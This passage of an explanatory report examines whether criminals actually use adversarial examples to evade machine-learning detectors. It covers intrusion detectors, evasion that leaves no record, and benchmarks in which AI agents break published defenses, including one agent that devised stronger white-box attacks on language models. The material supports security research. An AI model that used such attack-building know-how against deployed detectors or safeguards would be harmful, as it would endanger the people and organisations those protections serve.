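| Pirated video streams | Pirates | Could see whether a stream stayed up | No sign of them |
| Cylance | Security researchers | Their own copy of the product | No |
| Proofpoint | Security researchers | Scores in email headers | Not stated |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals | The face check itself, plus stolen photographs | No sign of them |
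| Phishing pages, 2022 | Criminals | At most, slow feedback from a blocklist | No sign of them |
| Emails with hidden text, 2026 | Criminals | None needed | No sign of them |

### Network intrusion

Intrusion detectors monitor network traffic for signs of an attack, and many now use machine learning. Intruders want to evade them, so intrusion detection is a natural place to look for adversarial examples.

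*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives several reasons why gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical. Intruders don't have the detector's parameters, and the detector isn't meant to answer queries from outsiders. Its inputs also depend on one another. For example, a detector might record the number of packets, their total size and their average size. An intruder who sends more packets can't leave both of the other numbers unchanged, so many of the changes calculated from a gradient are impossible to carry out.

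The same paper cites Apruzzese as saying there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it doesn't add a new search for such attacks. It considers blind changes more practical, since an intruder can make them without knowing anything about the model.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that earlier reviews overlooked how often modern models change. An attack prepared against last month's model may fail against the current one. The spam experiments also suggest that updating a model can weaken attacks, since retraining restored most of the filters' performance, but attackers can update their methods too.

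### Evasion that nobody notices

The lack of recorded gradient attacks is much better evidence against widespread use than against occasional use by skilled attackers, because a successful attack may leave no record of its method. A malicious file that a scanner passes as harmless produces no alarm. If the victim discovers the damage later, the investigation may establish how the file arrived but not how its author chose the bytes. If each successful attack had a 1% chance of leading to a public report that identified the method, the chance of having no such report would be 61% after 50 attacks and below 1% after 500.

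An altered file also doesn't reliably show whether the attacker used gradients. Nasr and colleagues, whose Gmail study showed that gradients can help an attacker when a company publishes its model, considered the objection that real attackers don't compute them. They replied that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever worked best, which is much the same procedure as theirs but less efficient. The altered file might look the same either way, and the victim would suffer the same harm.

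The slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients therefore applies to only one way of making adversarial examples. An attacker who finds an equally effective change to the input by trial and error has still made an adversarial example.

Raff and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are mostly impractical, because an intruder who breaks in and steals a model usually has easier ways to do harm. In a hospital, altering a patient's record is simpler than altering a scan so that a model misreads it. This argument is reasonable for models that companies keep secret, but people got Gmail's file-type model and a copy of Cylance without breaking in.

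### AI agents that write attacks

Another reply is that gradient attacks are rare because they take expertise, which AI could supply. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break published defenses for image classifiers. The agent receives the paper and code for a defense and must write a program that produces images the defended model gets wrong.

The researchers searched over 600,000 papers for defenses and found 211 with usable descriptions and public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 working implementations. They added 24 from a self-study course whose creators had rewritten known defenses to be easy to follow. The table combines their results from March 2025 with those in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025.

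| Agent | Rewritten defenses broken | Original defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on original code, March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4 was only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tidy code but more than twice as good on the original code. The older model apparently had more trouble working with messy research software than figuring out how to attack a defense. Both models are now well over a year old, and AI has become much better at programming since, so current agents can probably break more defenses. In 2026, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues) reported that an AI coding agent had devised white-box attacks on language models that significantly outperformed all existing methods.

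Agents reduce the skill an attacker needs, but the agents in these tests had full access to the target. A criminal who can't see inside a phishing detector would still need to query it or use a surrogate model. This is easier with images, because anyone can already download surrogate models and the code for attacks that fool commercial AI models.

It's also unclear whether a lack of expertise in optimization is what holds criminals back. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks, not computing an adversarial example. The attacks must have no obvious common mark, he argued, because defenders would quickly learn to recognize it. He also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when many simpler attacks already get past detection. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him as an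 example of how security companies weigh costs.

AI agents could reduce that expense too, but they also make the simpler attacks easier. Barracuda says that criminals can use AI to write endless variations of hidden text, so that no two phishing emails look alike. A report by Emily Jia for the security company ReliaQuest found that criminals mostly use AI to save time and effort on methods that already work. If AI makes both approaches easier, criminals have no particular reason to switch to gradient-based attacks.

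Attackers would have a reason to use adversarial examples if simpler methods stopped working. Raff and colleagues expect that companies that improve only their ordinary security will eventually leave adversarial examples as the easiest way in. They think governments and banks should prepare first because their attackers have the most money or the most to gain. This is plausible, but they give no date, and in 2026 phishers were still using a trick that researchers had measured in 2005.
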